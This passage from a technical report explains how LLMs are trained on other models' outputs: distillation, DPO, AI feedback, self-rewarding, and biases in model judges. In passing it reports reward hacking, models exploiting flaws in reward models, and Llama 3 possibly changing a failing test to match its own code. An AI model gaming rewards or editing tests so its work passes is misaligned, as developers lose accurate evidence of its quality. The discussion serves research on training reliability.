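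NVIDIA used the method in Nemotron 3 Ultra for a similar reason. As a mixed stage includes more tasks, each task contributes fewer examples to every training step, and the tasks become harder to balance. NVIDIA trained more than ten specialists from versions of Ultra and sent each prompt to the specialist for its field. Where no specialist existed, a copy of the student served as the teacher. NVIDIA then trained additional specialists from the improved student and distilled a second time, so specialists trained from one version of the model taught the next.

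The two companies disagree about how to calculate the divergence. One method saves compute by using only the token that the student wrote. In the example above, if the student wrote "therefore", the signal would be ln(0.4/0.8) = −0.69, which makes the word less likely. If it wrote "wait", the signal would be ln(0.6/0.2) = +1.10. The average signal, weighted by the student's probabilities, is −0.335, the negative of the full divergence, but any single signal may be far from that average.

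DeepSeek found that this noise often made training unstable, so it compares every possible token at each position, more than 100,000 in all. In NVIDIA's preliminary experiments, comparing many tokens brought no improvement and consistently did worse on some agent tasks. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* suggests that a teacher's full set of probabilities may be unreliable when the student's text is unlike anything the teacher would write. The two companies used different models, tasks and training systems, so neither result shows which method is better in general.

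### When a better teacher does not help

NVIDIA measured how much of the gap between the student and each specialist the distillation closed.

| Test | Student before | Student after | Specialist | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 44.5 | 54.0 | 50.0 | 173% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repair) | 65.8 | 71.7 | 72.5 | 88% |
| GDPVal (office work) | 28.9 | 46.7 | 49.5 | 86% |
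| BrowseComp (web research) | 31.0 | 44.4 | 51.0 | 67% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming contests) | 87.4 | 89.0 | 92.4 | 32% |
| HLE (expert questions, no tools) | 25.6 | 26.7 | 32.1 | 17% |

On Terminal Bench, the student beat its specialist teacher by four points. NVIDIA suggests that the student learned something useful from the office-work specialist, since the gain was largest on data science tasks. A student with several teachers can outperform one of them without exceeding their combined abilities, so this result is weak evidence against the idea that the teachers limit how good the student can get.

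The student gained least on HLE, a set of very hard questions from many fields. The reasoning specialist had trained on a large amount of text from DeepSeek-V4-Pro that the student had not seen. On-policy distillation scores only what the student writes, so the teacher can rarely reinforce a line of reasoning that the student almost never produces.

A mismatch in style can cause a similar problem. NVIDIA partly fixed this by briefly fine-tuning the student, before distillation, on data like that used to train the specialists. After distillation, the student scored 46.7 on GDPVal, compared with 35.3 without this warm-up, and 44.4 on BrowseComp, compared with 33.0. On HLE the score barely changed (26.7 compared with 26.3), so the student probably lacked more than the right style there.

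Hong, Motwani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of On-Policy Distillation*, examined why a stronger teacher sometimes improves a student less. They compared two teachers for students with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. One was a model of the student's size that had improved through reinforcement learning, and the other was a larger model from the same family with higher benchmark scores. Students gained substantially from the same-size teachers but little from the larger ones.

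The researchers explain this by splitting the size of each training update into three factors:

‖u‖² = P × A × C

Here u is the average update to the student's parameters. P is the strength of the disagreement between teacher and student, A is how readily the student's parameters respond to it, and C is how well the updates from different positions agree. If one position pushes a parameter up and another pushes it down by the same amount, they cancel and C is zero. A large disagreement can therefore produce very little learning.

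The corrections also differed with the size of the teacher. The same-size teachers' strongest corrections tended to fall at the start of sentences and on words that direct the reasoning, such as those marking a decision to go back and check. The larger teachers' corrections fell more on technical details, such as numbers and mathematical facts.

A student that matches its teacher more closely does not necessarily give better answers. An update that improves agreement in one place also changes the student's predictions elsewhere, and may lead it to start arguments that it can't finish. The teacher then scores confused text, which makes its feedback less reliable. Hong and colleagues found that on-policy distillation alone could make the output of weak students worse.

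Imitating a teacher model's finished answers can prepare a student model for on-policy distillation. After enough of this preparation, on-policy distillation substantially improved the results of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models on AIME problems, compared with preparation alone. The preparation did not significantly raise accuracy by itself, so a developer who tested the model before distillation could wrongly conclude that the preparation was useless.

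### Teachers from other companies

NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 began with another company's model. Two years later, the supervised fine-tuning data for Nemotron 3 Ultra came largely from models by OpenAI (gpt-oss) and the Chinese companies Alibaba (Qwen), DeepSeek, MiniMax and Zhipu (GLM).

| Task | Models that wrote the answers |
|---|---|
| Programming contests | gpt-oss-120b |
| Mathematics and proofs | DeepSeek-V3.2, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale |
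| Command-line tasks | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
| Web research | MiniMax 2.1, MiniMax 2.5, GLM-5.1, gpt-oss-120b |
| Software repair | MiniMax-M2.5, Qwen3-Coder-480B |
| Conversation | GLM-5 |

The largest sets contained 3.7 million mathematical solutions, not counting proofs, and 3.5 million programming solutions. For conversation, GLM-5 wrote several answers to each prompt and NVIDIA's own reward model chose the best, as in Llama 3's training rounds.

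Like Llama 3's apologies, these models' habits could appear in otherwise successful work. A model could repair a program but leave debugging commands in the code, never run the tests, or keep repeating the same edits. NVIDIA excluded such sessions because the student model would have copied the behavior along with the solution.

The outside models taught through text. For on-policy distillation, which needs the teacher's probabilities, NVIDIA used its own specialists.

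The reasoning specialist is another test of whether a model can outperform its teacher. NVIDIA fine-tuned it on 40 billion tokens, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro writing the solutions in mathematics, science and programming, and then applied reinforcement learning. On IMOAnswerBench, a set of olympiad-level mathematics problems, the specialist scored 92.5, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 88.0 at its "high" reasoning setting. On HLE, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored higher, at 34.5 against 32.1. The specialist surpassed its teacher in mathematics, but it had not learned from the teacher alone. For mathematics problems with a known answer, NVIDIA kept only the solutions that gpt-oss-120b judged to match that answer, and the later reinforcement learning improved results in every field.

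NVIDIA's next release, described in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), learned from an even wider mix of models. The 120-billion-parameter Nemotron 3.5 Super first learned to match the probabilities of Nemotron 3 Ultra's base model over a trillion tokens. Qwen models had written part of that base model's pretraining text, so they could have influenced Super indirectly. During fine-tuning, Super learned mathematics and science from Kimi K3, proofs from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and competitive programming from GLM-5.2. Qwen, Kimi and Google's Gemma models also wrote conversations for it.

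Ultra's results largely stopped improving after one pass through the data with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as its main reasoning teacher, whereas Super's kept improving over several passes with Kimi K3 in that role. NVIDIA suspects that Kimi K3's reasoning is more concise and denser in information, so a smaller student needs to train on it more than once. This remains a guess, because the student changed at the same time as the teacher.

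On-policy distillation also needed careful timing. Some of Super's scores peaked within a few steps and then fell, so NVIDIA split the process into two short stages, of 30 and 40 steps, and trained the slower-improving skills mostly in the second. In that stage, prompts that had gone to the agent and reasoning specialists went instead to a frozen copy of the student from the end of the first stage. The copy has no effect while the student's predictions match its own, and moves the student back toward it when they diverge.

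The finished Super scored 51.8% on SWE-bench Pro, a set of difficult software tasks, beating Nemotron 3 Ultra, which uses about 4.6 times as many parameters per token. A smaller student can therefore outperform a larger model from its own lineage on at least one demanding test, but Super had also learned from newer outside models and software repositories, and through its own reinforcement learning.

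## Models supplying the preferences and feedback

People originally made all of the comparisons used in preference training, but since 2022 developers have increasingly used models to make them. A model judge's choices determine which behaviors become stronger in its successor, even if the successor is never trained on text the judge wrote.

### From several answers to a training step

A typical preference pair comes about in four steps:

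1. One or more models write several answers to the same prompt.
2. A judge scores each answer, or compares the answers two at a time.
3. The developer stores the prompt with a better answer, called the chosen one, and a worse answer, called the rejected one.
4. The developer trains the model on the stored pairs.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) carries out the last step by minimizing this loss:

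L = −ln σ( β · ln[π(y_c|x) / π_ref(y_c|x)] − β · ln[π(y_r|x) / π_ref(y_r|x)] )

Here x is the prompt, y_c the chosen answer and y_r the rejected one. The model in training is π, and π_ref is a frozen copy of it from before training. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how much a change in probability counts. The loss rewards the model for favoring the chosen answer over the rejected one more strongly than the frozen copy does.

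At the start the model and its copy are identical, so both terms are zero and the loss is 0.693. Suppose β is 0.1, and training raises the log-probability of the chosen answer by 4 and lowers that of the rejected answer by 6. The difference between the terms is then 0.1 × 10 = 1, and the loss falls to 0.313. The loss would also be 0.313 if the chosen answer's log-probability fell by 5 and the rejected answer's fell by 15. Because the loss depends only on the difference between the two changes, training can reduce it while making the model less likely to give the chosen answer.

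According to the *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report*, when NVIDIA trained the model to prefer chosen answers over rejected ones, the probabilities of both fell steadily as the gap between them grew, even when the chosen answers were good. NVIDIA added a second loss that rewards imitating the chosen answer, and used only pairs whose chosen answer was of high quality.

A developer can also skip the stored pairs and have the judge score new answers during reinforcement learning. The model then gets feedback on its current answers, but it also gets many more chances to find answers that the judge overrates.

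### Written principles and GPT-4's rankings

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes how the company trained a harmless assistant using a short list of principles supplied by people, with no human labels of harm. In the first stage, the model answered harmful requests, then criticized and rewrote its answers according to a principle, and Anthropic fine-tuned it on the rewritten versions. In the second stage, the model chose the better answer in each pair according to a principle. Anthropic trained a preference model on those choices and on human judgements of helpfulness, then used the preference model's scores for reinforcement learning.

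Besides saving on labels, Anthropic wanted an assistant that would explain its objections instead of dodging the question, and rules that anyone could read and the company could change without collecting new human feedback. However, the rules don't show how the judge model will apply them. This matters because two models can interpret "choose the less harmful answer" differently, and the successor learns from the judge's interpretation.

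Reinforcement learning from AI feedback became the general name for this approach. *RLAIF* (Lee et al., Google, 2023) compared it with human feedback on summarizing text. People preferred summaries from the model trained on AI feedback to those from a model with only supervised fine-tuning 71% of the time, compared with 73% for the model trained on human feedback. Summaries are short and fairly easy to compare, so the result does not show whether AI feedback works as well on tasks that are harder to judge.

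UltraFeedback (2023) brought the practice to developers with small budgets. It collected about 64,000 prompts, had four models from a larger pool answer each one, and used GPT-4 to score the answers for instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Researchers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used this data to train Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model. For each prompt, they used the answer GPT-4 scored highest as the chosen one and a random one of the other three as the rejected one. Zephyr scored 7.34 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, compared with 6.86 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model.

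GPT-4 also graded Zephyr's answers on MT-Bench. Zephyr had learned to write what GPT-4 preferred, so the score can't show how much of the improvement a human reader would notice.

Tülu 3, an open model released in 2024 by the Allen Institute for AI, followed the same recipe with GPT-4o as the judge. Its developers included answers from the Tülu model itself alongside those from other models. This makes the pairs more useful, because a model gains little from learning to avoid mistakes it would never make.

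### A model that judges itself

UltraFeedback, Zephyr and Tülu 3 all depended on OpenAI's models as judges. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, used one model both to write answers and to judge them. They argued that human preferences may limit a reward model to human-level judgement, and that a frozen reward model cannot improve alongside the language model. Llama 2 70B wrote several answers to each prompt, scored them, and trained on the resulting preference pairs with DPO. The improved model wrote and scored the answers for the next round.

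The judging prompt used an additive five-point scale. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reproduces the prompt, which gave an answer one point for being relevant, a second for covering a substantial part of the question, and a third for usefully answering its basic elements. Such a scale measures whether an answer looks responsive and complete, which a model can often judge without knowing whether the answer is true.

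After three rounds, the model beat Claude 2, Gemini Pro and an early GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a GPT-4 model compares answers to everyday requests. Yuan and colleagues found that its judging had improved along with its answers. The result shows that a model's own choices can help improve it, at least in style and helpfulness. It is weaker evidence of general ability, since another model did the grading.

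*Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) notes that existing self-rewarding methods perform poorly in mathematics. A model that cannot solve a problem often cannot tell whether a solution is correct either. The paper's method has the model judge each step of a solution instead of the whole.

The judge can also fail to improve along with the answers, because the original method's training pairs teach the model to answer but don't directly teach it to judge. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, explains that a judge that stops improving gives less and less useful feedback and leads to reward hacking, in which the model learns to get high scores without giving better answers. A follow-up method, Meta-Rewarding, adds a third role, in which the same model evaluates its own judgements, and trains on those comparisons too. It also corrects for length, because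 judges tend to favor long answers.

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyzes a simplified version of the method theoretically. In this version, the reward for an answer is the log-probability that the current model gives it, so training makes likely answers even more likely. This helps if the model's most probable answers are usually its best ones, but otherwise it strengthens the model's errors, with no one outside the loop to correct them.

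### Nemotron-4's change of judge

To build varied preference pairs for Nemotron-4, NVIDIA had several intermediate versions of the model answer each prompt. To make harder pairs, it drew several answers from its best version at the time. It used three kinds of judge to compare the answers.

NVIDIA could check responses to some prompts without relying on a judge's opinion. The training sets of two mathematics benchmarks include answers, and a short program can check whether a response has, for example, the three paragraphs its prompt asked for. NVIDIA used a response that passed the check as the chosen one and a response that failed as the rejected one.

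Most prompts have no such test. In early versions of the dataset, NVIDIA had a model compare two answers twice, with their order swapped the second time, and kept the pair only if the model picked the same answer both times. Later, NVIDIA replaced this judge with the reward model trained on its 10,000 human preference examples. The reward model predicts separate scores for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and a weighted sum gives the total. NVIDIA found that this design was better than simple ranking at separating helpfulness from length.

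The reason for the switch was the scores on RewardBench, which tests how often a judge picks the better of two answers. On its hard chat comparisons, where the two answers are hard to tell apart, the reward model scored 0.87 and the model judge scored 0.54. The judge was therefore barely better than guessing, which would score 0.50, on the pairs where a judge matters most.

Other prompted models did better than NVIDIA's judge on the same comparisons. GPT-4o scored 0.70, and an early 2024 version of GPT-4 scored 0.74. The reward model still scored higher than all of them, but part of its lead over NVIDIA's judge therefore came from the choice of judge. On ordinary chat comparisons, GPT-4o scored slightly higher than the reward model, at 0.97 against 0.96.

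A reward model also gives the size of a difference, which DPO ignores. If two answers score 4.0 and 3.8, DPO still pushes them apart as far as it can, and the model unlearns a good answer because it came second. NVIDIA's alternative, reward-aware preference optimization, gives the gap a target:

L = D[ β · ln(π(y_c|x) / π_ref(y_c|x)) − β · ln(π(y_r|x) / π_ref(y_r|x)) ‖ η · (r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)) ]

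The left side is the same gap as in DPO. On the right, r is the reward model's score, and NVIDIA set η to 1. D measures the distance between the two sides after σ turns each into a probability, so it is zero when they match. In the example, the target is 0.2, so if the model's gap has already reached 1, the distance is 0.075 and training narrows the gap.

On IFEval, a test of following exact instructions, DPO had raised the score only from 61.4 to 61.7. One round of the new method raised it to 78.2. For that round, NVIDIA also increased the data from 160,000 preference pairs to 300,000 and loosened the quality filter, so the new loss function may not account for all of the gain.

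For Llama 3, Meta had people supply the preferences. Models wrote the answers, usually two different versions for each prompt, and human annotators picked the better one and marked how much better it was. They could also edit it into a third, still better answer. Human preferences influenced both Meta's and NVIDIA's models, but at Meta people judged the actual pairs used in preference training. NVIDIA used 10,000 human examples to train a reward model, which then judged the answers for a dataset thirty times as large, so any systematic error in the reward model would recur throughout that dataset.

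### Reward models that reason

A conventional reward model takes an answer and outputs a score. A generative reward model writes out its reasoning before it judges the answer, and a developer can change its criteria by changing its instructions. By 2026, both DeepSeek and NVIDIA were using generative reward models.

DeepSeek took this approach furthest. *DeepSeek-V4* describes dropping conventional reward models for tasks that are hard to verify. DeepSeek wrote rubrics, which are lists of what a good answer should contain, and had the model in training grade its own work against them. Reinforcement learning improved the model's grading as well as its answers, whereas the original self-rewarding method improved only the answers. DeepSeek needed only a small, varied set of human annotations.

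DeepSeek considers the resulting scores highly robust, but its description of the method doesn't include how often they agree with people's scores. That would be worth knowing, because the survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) warns that accurate rewards are harder to ensure when the same model writes the answers and rewards them. If the model has learned something false, it can repeat the error in its answer and then approve it, and a rubric helps only if it covers that point.

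For *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA used a separate reward model. It built this by training a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on human preference data, including votes from LMArena, a public site for comparing chatbots. The reward model could also follow stated principles, which NVIDIA used to guide Nemotron's behavior on safety and how it describes its identity.

*Nemotron 3 Ultra*, which describes a larger model, reports that this arrangement works less well as models become more capable, because they increasingly exploit flaws in the reward model, especially when it is smaller or weaker than they are. Reasoning reduced the problem but left substantial failures, so NVIDIA trained a new reward model on top of Ultra itself. After each round of reinforcement learning, the company used internal tests to find weaknesses and collected data to address them. The reward model followed written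 principles, so NVIDIA could change what it rewarded without retraining it.

A strong model therefore seems to need a judge about as strong as itself, and the easiest one to get is a copy of the model or a closely related one. This makes it important to know how models judge their own outputs and those of related models.

### Preference for related models

In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) measured this preference in four families of open models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Judges from every family compared answers from every pair of families, seeing the answers in both orders, which gave 9,312 judgements. No judge graded its own answers.

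Awuni and colleagues measured how much a judge model favors its own family by comparing its support for that family's answers with other judges' support for the same answers. Qwen's answers received 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the others, and Yi's received 49.7% from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the others. The bias was 7.6 points in both cases, 8.4 for Gemma and 3.4 for Llama. Comparing how often a judge sides with its own family and with the other families is misleading, because the result also reflects differences in answer quality. That method gives a bias of 16 points for Qwen, whose answers the judges collectively rated the best of the four, and about zero for Yi, whose answers they rated the worst.

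Better answers do not seem to explain the family effect, which did not shrink when the researchers accounted for human verdicts on some of the same pairs. Familiarity may explain much of it. Judges gave each token in their own family's text about twice the probability they gave tokens in other families' text, and adjusting for this reduced the measured effect by 61%. This is a correlation, and some other property could make a text both easier to predict and more attractive to the judge.

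*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) reports the same tendency in judges that handle images as well as text. Every judge tested favored its own output, and in nine of 12 pairings between different Qwen-based models, the judge was also biased toward the other model's output.

The preference can reach a model from another family through its training data. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each write answers to 30,000 prompts, then fine-tuned copies of the same base model on the three sets of answers. The three teachers then judged the students against each other. The leakage score measures how far a student's win rate under its own teacher exceeds its average win rate under its own and its opponent's teachers, as a share of that average. If each of two students wins 62% of the time under its own teacher and 38%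 under the other's, the average is 50% and the score is 12/50, or 24%.

When Mistral 7B was trained on data from GPT-4o or Gemini, its score depended on how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the data.

| Relation between the data's author and the judge | Leakage score (%) |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6 |
| Author had been fine-tuned on the judge's answers, same prompts | 19.3 |
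| Author had been fine-tuned on the judge's answers, new prompts | 22.3 |
| Same family, same series | 8.9 |
| Same family, different series | 2.8 |

The second and third rows are the most troubling for a developer because the judge's own text never reached the final student directly. But the effect was close to zero between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, and the experiment does not show why.

Fine-tuning a student on a teacher's answers gave a leakage score of 23.6%, while DPO on the teacher's preferences gave 5.2%. Using a model as the judge in preference training therefore distorts its later verdicts much less than using it to write the answers. Leakage was higher on subjective tasks such as writing than on mathematics, and it rose steadily with the share of the teacher's text in the training data, with no safe threshold.

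A developer can't solve this by hiding the source. When asked which answers came from their own students, the judges did about as well as guessing. A small classifier could still tell the three students apart 82% of the time, so their answers differed in recognizable ways. Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to remove these differences. With a newer Gemini judge, removing the style cut the leakage score for the GPT and Gemini pair from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing the formatting cut it to 9.8%.

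They also tested remedies on pairs that people had labelled, with GPT-4 judging models trained on its output. They measured how much more often GPT-4's mistakes favored the related model than the other one. This score was 17.8 without any remedy, 18.3 when GPT-4 was told to be impartial, and 15.6 when it reasoned before judging. Adjusting its verdicts with a separate set of examples lowered the score the most, to 7.3, but this requires knowing in advance which models are related to the judge.

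When one model writes both answers, as in self-rewarding, family preference can't favor either one. A preference for predictable text can still favor the more typical answer, which is not necessarily the better one.

### Length and formatting

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five widely used models as judges on pairs of answers designed to differ in only one feature. In the length test, one answer was about 2.8 times as long as the other but added no new facts. In the formatting test, both answers had the same content, but one used markdown headings, bullet points and bold text, and the other was plain prose. The score is the share of verdicts for the longer or formatted answer minus the share against it, so an unbiased judge would score zero.

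| Judge | Bias toward length | Bias toward markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Length bias is not a fixed property of model judges. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the padded answers, so the Gemini scores may partly reflect a preference for familiar text, although Llama's score was the highest. All five judges could recognize useful length. They preferred a full answer to a cut-off version of it 88% to 100% of the time.

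Formatting had a larger effect on most of the judges. People may like bullet points too, so Soumik had two annotators judge 30 of the pairs. They chose markdown 57% of the time, whereas every judge except GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Thirty pairs is a small sample, but the gap is wide. A developer who builds preference data with such a judge will teach the next model to add bullet points that readers did not ask for.

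Asking the judge to reason step by step before its verdict reduced formatting bias somewhat, from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude. Stripping the formatting before judging would be more thorough where formatting is not part of the task. None of the remedies Soumik tried for length bias worked across all the judges. NVIDIA's separate score for verbosity and Meta-Rewarding's length correction address length bias in training instead, but both require the developer to know which way the judge is biased.

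### The order of the answers

The most basic test of a model used as a judge is whether it picks the same answer when the two answers swap positions. In the study by Awuni and colleagues, 55.4% of verdicts reversed overall. Gemma reversed 78.8% of its verdicts, Yi 53.4%, Llama 47.3% and Qwen 42.1%.

Ordinary inconsistency cannot produce the highest of these rates. Suppose a judge has a real preference and follows it with probability p each time. It reverses when it follows the preference once and departs from it once, so the probability of a reversal is

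2p(1 − p)

which is never more than 50%. A judge that ignores the content and picks the first answer with probability q reverses whenever it picks the same position twice, with probability

q² + (1 − q)²

Gemma's 78.8% would require q to be about 0.88, which means that position alone would determine nearly nine in ten of its single verdicts.

Soumik found almost no position bias, at most 0.04 on the same scale from −1 to 1. Soumik's judges were mostly newer commercial systems, which compared two identical answers and could call a tie. The other study used older open models, which compared two different answers and rarely called ties. Newer judges probably do have less position bias, but a test with identical answers can miss a judge whose choice between two different answers depends on their order.

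NVIDIA swapped the order of the two answers and required the same verdict both times, which removes pairs decided purely by position. The effect on accuracy depends on how a developer treats pairs whose two verdicts disagree. Soumik counted them as ties, which raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with people from 63.5% to 68.2% on 400 ordinary comparisons. On trick comparisons, where the worse answer is superficially attractive, it lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 73.4% to 62.3% because it turned correct verdicts into ties. In preference data, a developer can drop these pairs and lose data instead of accuracy, but with the judges that Awuni and colleagues tested, this would remove more than half of the data.

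Swapping also does not correct family preference, and may concentrate it. The average family bias was 21.1 points among pairs with consistent verdicts, compared with 6.7 over all pairs. Awuni and colleagues caution that the consistent pairs are a selected group in which some judges count for more than others, but a developer who keeps only consistent verdicts makes the same selection.

Combining swapped order with a scoring rubric and step-by-step reasoning gave Soumik's best results. Agreement with people rose from 58.0% to 69.5% for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 63.5% to 71.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but barely changed for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. These figures may be closer to the highest achievable agreement than they look, since two human annotators in the study by Awuni and colleagues gave the same verdict on only 66.5% of pairs.

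### Adding more judges

A panel of judges from different companies could remedy all of these faults if the judges' errors cancelled out. Kohli (2026) tested this in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* with nine models from seven families. In the main task, the models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither, and 100 people had labelled each item.

The judges tended to make the same mistakes. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391, and a standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

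n = k / (1 + (k − 1) · φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation. Even an unlimited number of such judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes (1/0.391). The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. If the judges' errors had been independent, the panel would have been right about 94% of the time. On a second set of sentences, the panel did worse than its best member, at 77.7% against 84.2%.

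More elaborate ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the shortfall. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. In this test, the judges decided whether sentences follow from each other. Kohli repeated it on RewardBench, where judges compare chatbot answers, and the nine judges were again worth about two votes.

A developer gains more accuracy by finding the best single judge than by adding weaker ones. A panel can still keep one model family from dominating the verdicts. Awuni and colleagues compared a balanced panel of judges from four families with panels in which one judge shared a family with one of the candidates, and 18.5% of the outcomes changed.

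## Checking model outputs before training on them

Llama 3's two smaller models improved when trained on a larger model's code, but the largest did not improve when trained on its own. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives no scores for these experiments, but simple mathematics suggests why the largest model's own output was no help. Fine-tuning pushes up the log-probability of every answer in the training set. If the answers are plain samples from the model itself, the pushes cancel on average:

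E[∇ ln π(y|x)] = Σ_y π(y|x) · ∇ ln π(y|x) = ∇ Σ_y π(y|x) = ∇ 1 = 0

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x, and ∇ is the gradient, the direction in which an update would move the model's parameters. The probabilities of all possible answers always sum to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero and the updates from different answers cancel on average. In a finite sample they don't cancel exactly, but the remainder is noise. A check removes some answers and keeps others, so the updates no longer cancel on average.

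Changing how the model samples its answers also affects whether training on them helps. In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) at Apple fine-tuned six models on the models' own unchecked solutions, and all six improved on LiveCodeBench. The researchers had adjusted the randomness of the sampling and cut off unlikely tokens, so the training text differed from the models' ordinary output. These changes can't fully explain the improvement, because Lee and Liang (2026) also cut off unlikely tokens in *Self-Verified Distillation*, yet training on unchecked solutions made Qwen3-4B worse at LiveCodeBench. Training on solutions that had passed a check improved it. Meta's finding therefore doesn't always hold, but training on unchecked output doesn't reliably improve a model.

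### Running the code

Meta's remedy was to run the code and let errors decide what to keep. The process had five steps:

1. Llama 3 read a random snippet of code and wrote a programming problem inspired by it, which kept the problems varied.
2. It wrote a solution and explained its reasoning in comments.
3. A parser and a linter, which find faults without running a program, looked for syntax errors, missing imports and similar mistakes.
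4. Llama 3 wrote unit tests, and the Llama Team's system ran them on the solution in an isolated environment.
5. If anything failed, Llama 3 received the problem, the faulty code and the error messages, and revised its work.

The training set contained only dialogues that passed every check, about one million in total. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first and then corrected. These are probably among the most useful examples, since the model's first attempt had failed.

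The fourth step is the weak point because, after a failed test, Llama 3 could either fix the code or change the test to match the code. Sometimes the test is wrong, but a pass after the test is changed shows only that the code and the test agree. If Llama 3 misread a problem and sorted a list in the wrong direction, its test could easily check for the same wrong order. The Llama Team acknowledged that these checks only approximate correctness.

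Running a program also reveals little about the quality of its documentation. For such tasks, Llama 3 described existing code, rewrote the code from the description alone, and then judged how faithful the result was to the original. This produced about 1.2 million dialogues. The original code serves as a reference, but a model still makes the comparison. In mathematics, the Llama 3 team compared final answers with known ones and trained reward models to find faulty reasoning steps.

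### The arithmetic of selection

Suppose 40% of a model's answers are right, and a check accepts 90% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it keeps 36 right ones and 12 wrong ones, so 75% of the kept data is right. In general,

share right after the check = p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)·b)

where p is the share right before the check, a is the acceptance rate for right answers and b is the rate for wrong ones. For a given p, the result depends only on the ratio of a to b. A stricter check that accepts 45% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones would keep only 21 answers instead of 48, but 86% of them would be right.

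In *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured whether that trade is worthwhile. They had Qwen3-4B write solutions to programming problems, checked the solutions with hidden tests, and built training sets of 1,300 solutions, varying the share that were correct. Before training on these sets, the model solved 20.4% of new problems on the first try.

| Share of training solutions that are correct (%) | Gain on new problems (points) |
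|---|---|
| 100 | 7.39 |
| 75 | 5.37 |
| 50 | 3.59 |
| 25 | 1.89 |

The gain is almost exactly proportional to the share of correct solutions. In a related experiment, training on a set with no fully correct solutions left first-try accuracy unchanged, so the wrong solutions did harm mainly by taking the place of right ones. But the chance of solving a problem at least once in eight tries also fell by about three points.

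Losing correct solutions made almost no difference. When Zhou and colleagues hid three quarters of the correct solutions to every problem and filled the set from the rest, the result changed by 0.03 points. Letting in a quarter of wrong solutions lowered it by 1.58 points. Drawing four times as many candidates added 1.62 points with a strict check, but had no detectable effect with a check that accepted partly working programs. A developer who can draw many candidates should therefore choose the stricter check.

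This holds for training that imitates the accepted answers and ignores the rest. Reinforcement learning also makes rejected answers less likely, so a check that wrongly rejects a good answer teaches the model to avoid it. Zhou and colleagues saw this effect when they switched to reinforcement learning.

### A blind spot

A single acceptance rate for wrong answers hides an important difference between them. A check may catch most errors and miss one kind every time. Suppose again that 40% of answers are right and the check accepts 90% of those. Another 10% contain an error that the check never catches, and the remaining 50% are wrong in ways that it accepts only 10% of the time. If each new model reproduces the kept data exactly, the proportions change as follows (rounded):

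| Model | Right (%) | Wrong, always accepted (%) | Wrong, usually rejected (%) | Pass the check (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40 | 10 | 50 | 51 |
| Second | 71 | 20 | 10 | 84 |
| Third | 76 | 23 | 1 | 91 |
| Fourth | 74 | 26 | 0 | 92 |
| Fifth | 72 | 28 | 0 | 93 |

Accuracy rises quickly while there are ordinary errors to remove. After that, each round discards a tenth of the right answers and none of the undetected errors, so accuracy keeps falling. After 14 rounds, wrong answers outnumber right ones. The pass rate rises throughout, so a developer who watched only that number would think the answers were still improving.

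The calculation assumes that the prompts, the check and its acceptance rates never change, that nobody adds human data, and that a model learns only the proportions in its training set. Real training breaks all of these assumptions, and the turning point after two rounds comes from the numbers chosen. More generally, though, repeated selection by the same check favors the outputs it is most likely to accept, right or wrong.

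The main experiment by Zhou and colleagues may contain a mild case. A 14-billion-parameter model wrote complete small video games, and the check kept every game that launched without an error. Over three rounds, the share of games that launched rose from 8.8% to 42.2% on types of game that were absent from the training data. The share that launched and also followed their written brief rose from 5.0% to 14.4%, according to a model judge that played no part in training. But among the games that launched, the share that followed the brief fell from about 57% to 34%. Part of that fall may come from harder briefs, for which the first model rarely produced a game that launched.

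### When checking is easier than answering

Tests and answer keys bring in information from outside the model. Where neither exists, developers often have the model check its own answers, even though models are biased judges. Self-checking can help only if the model is better at recognizing good answers than at producing them.

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned this condition into a quantity called the generation-verification gap:

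gap(f, g) = J(f filtered by g) − J(f)

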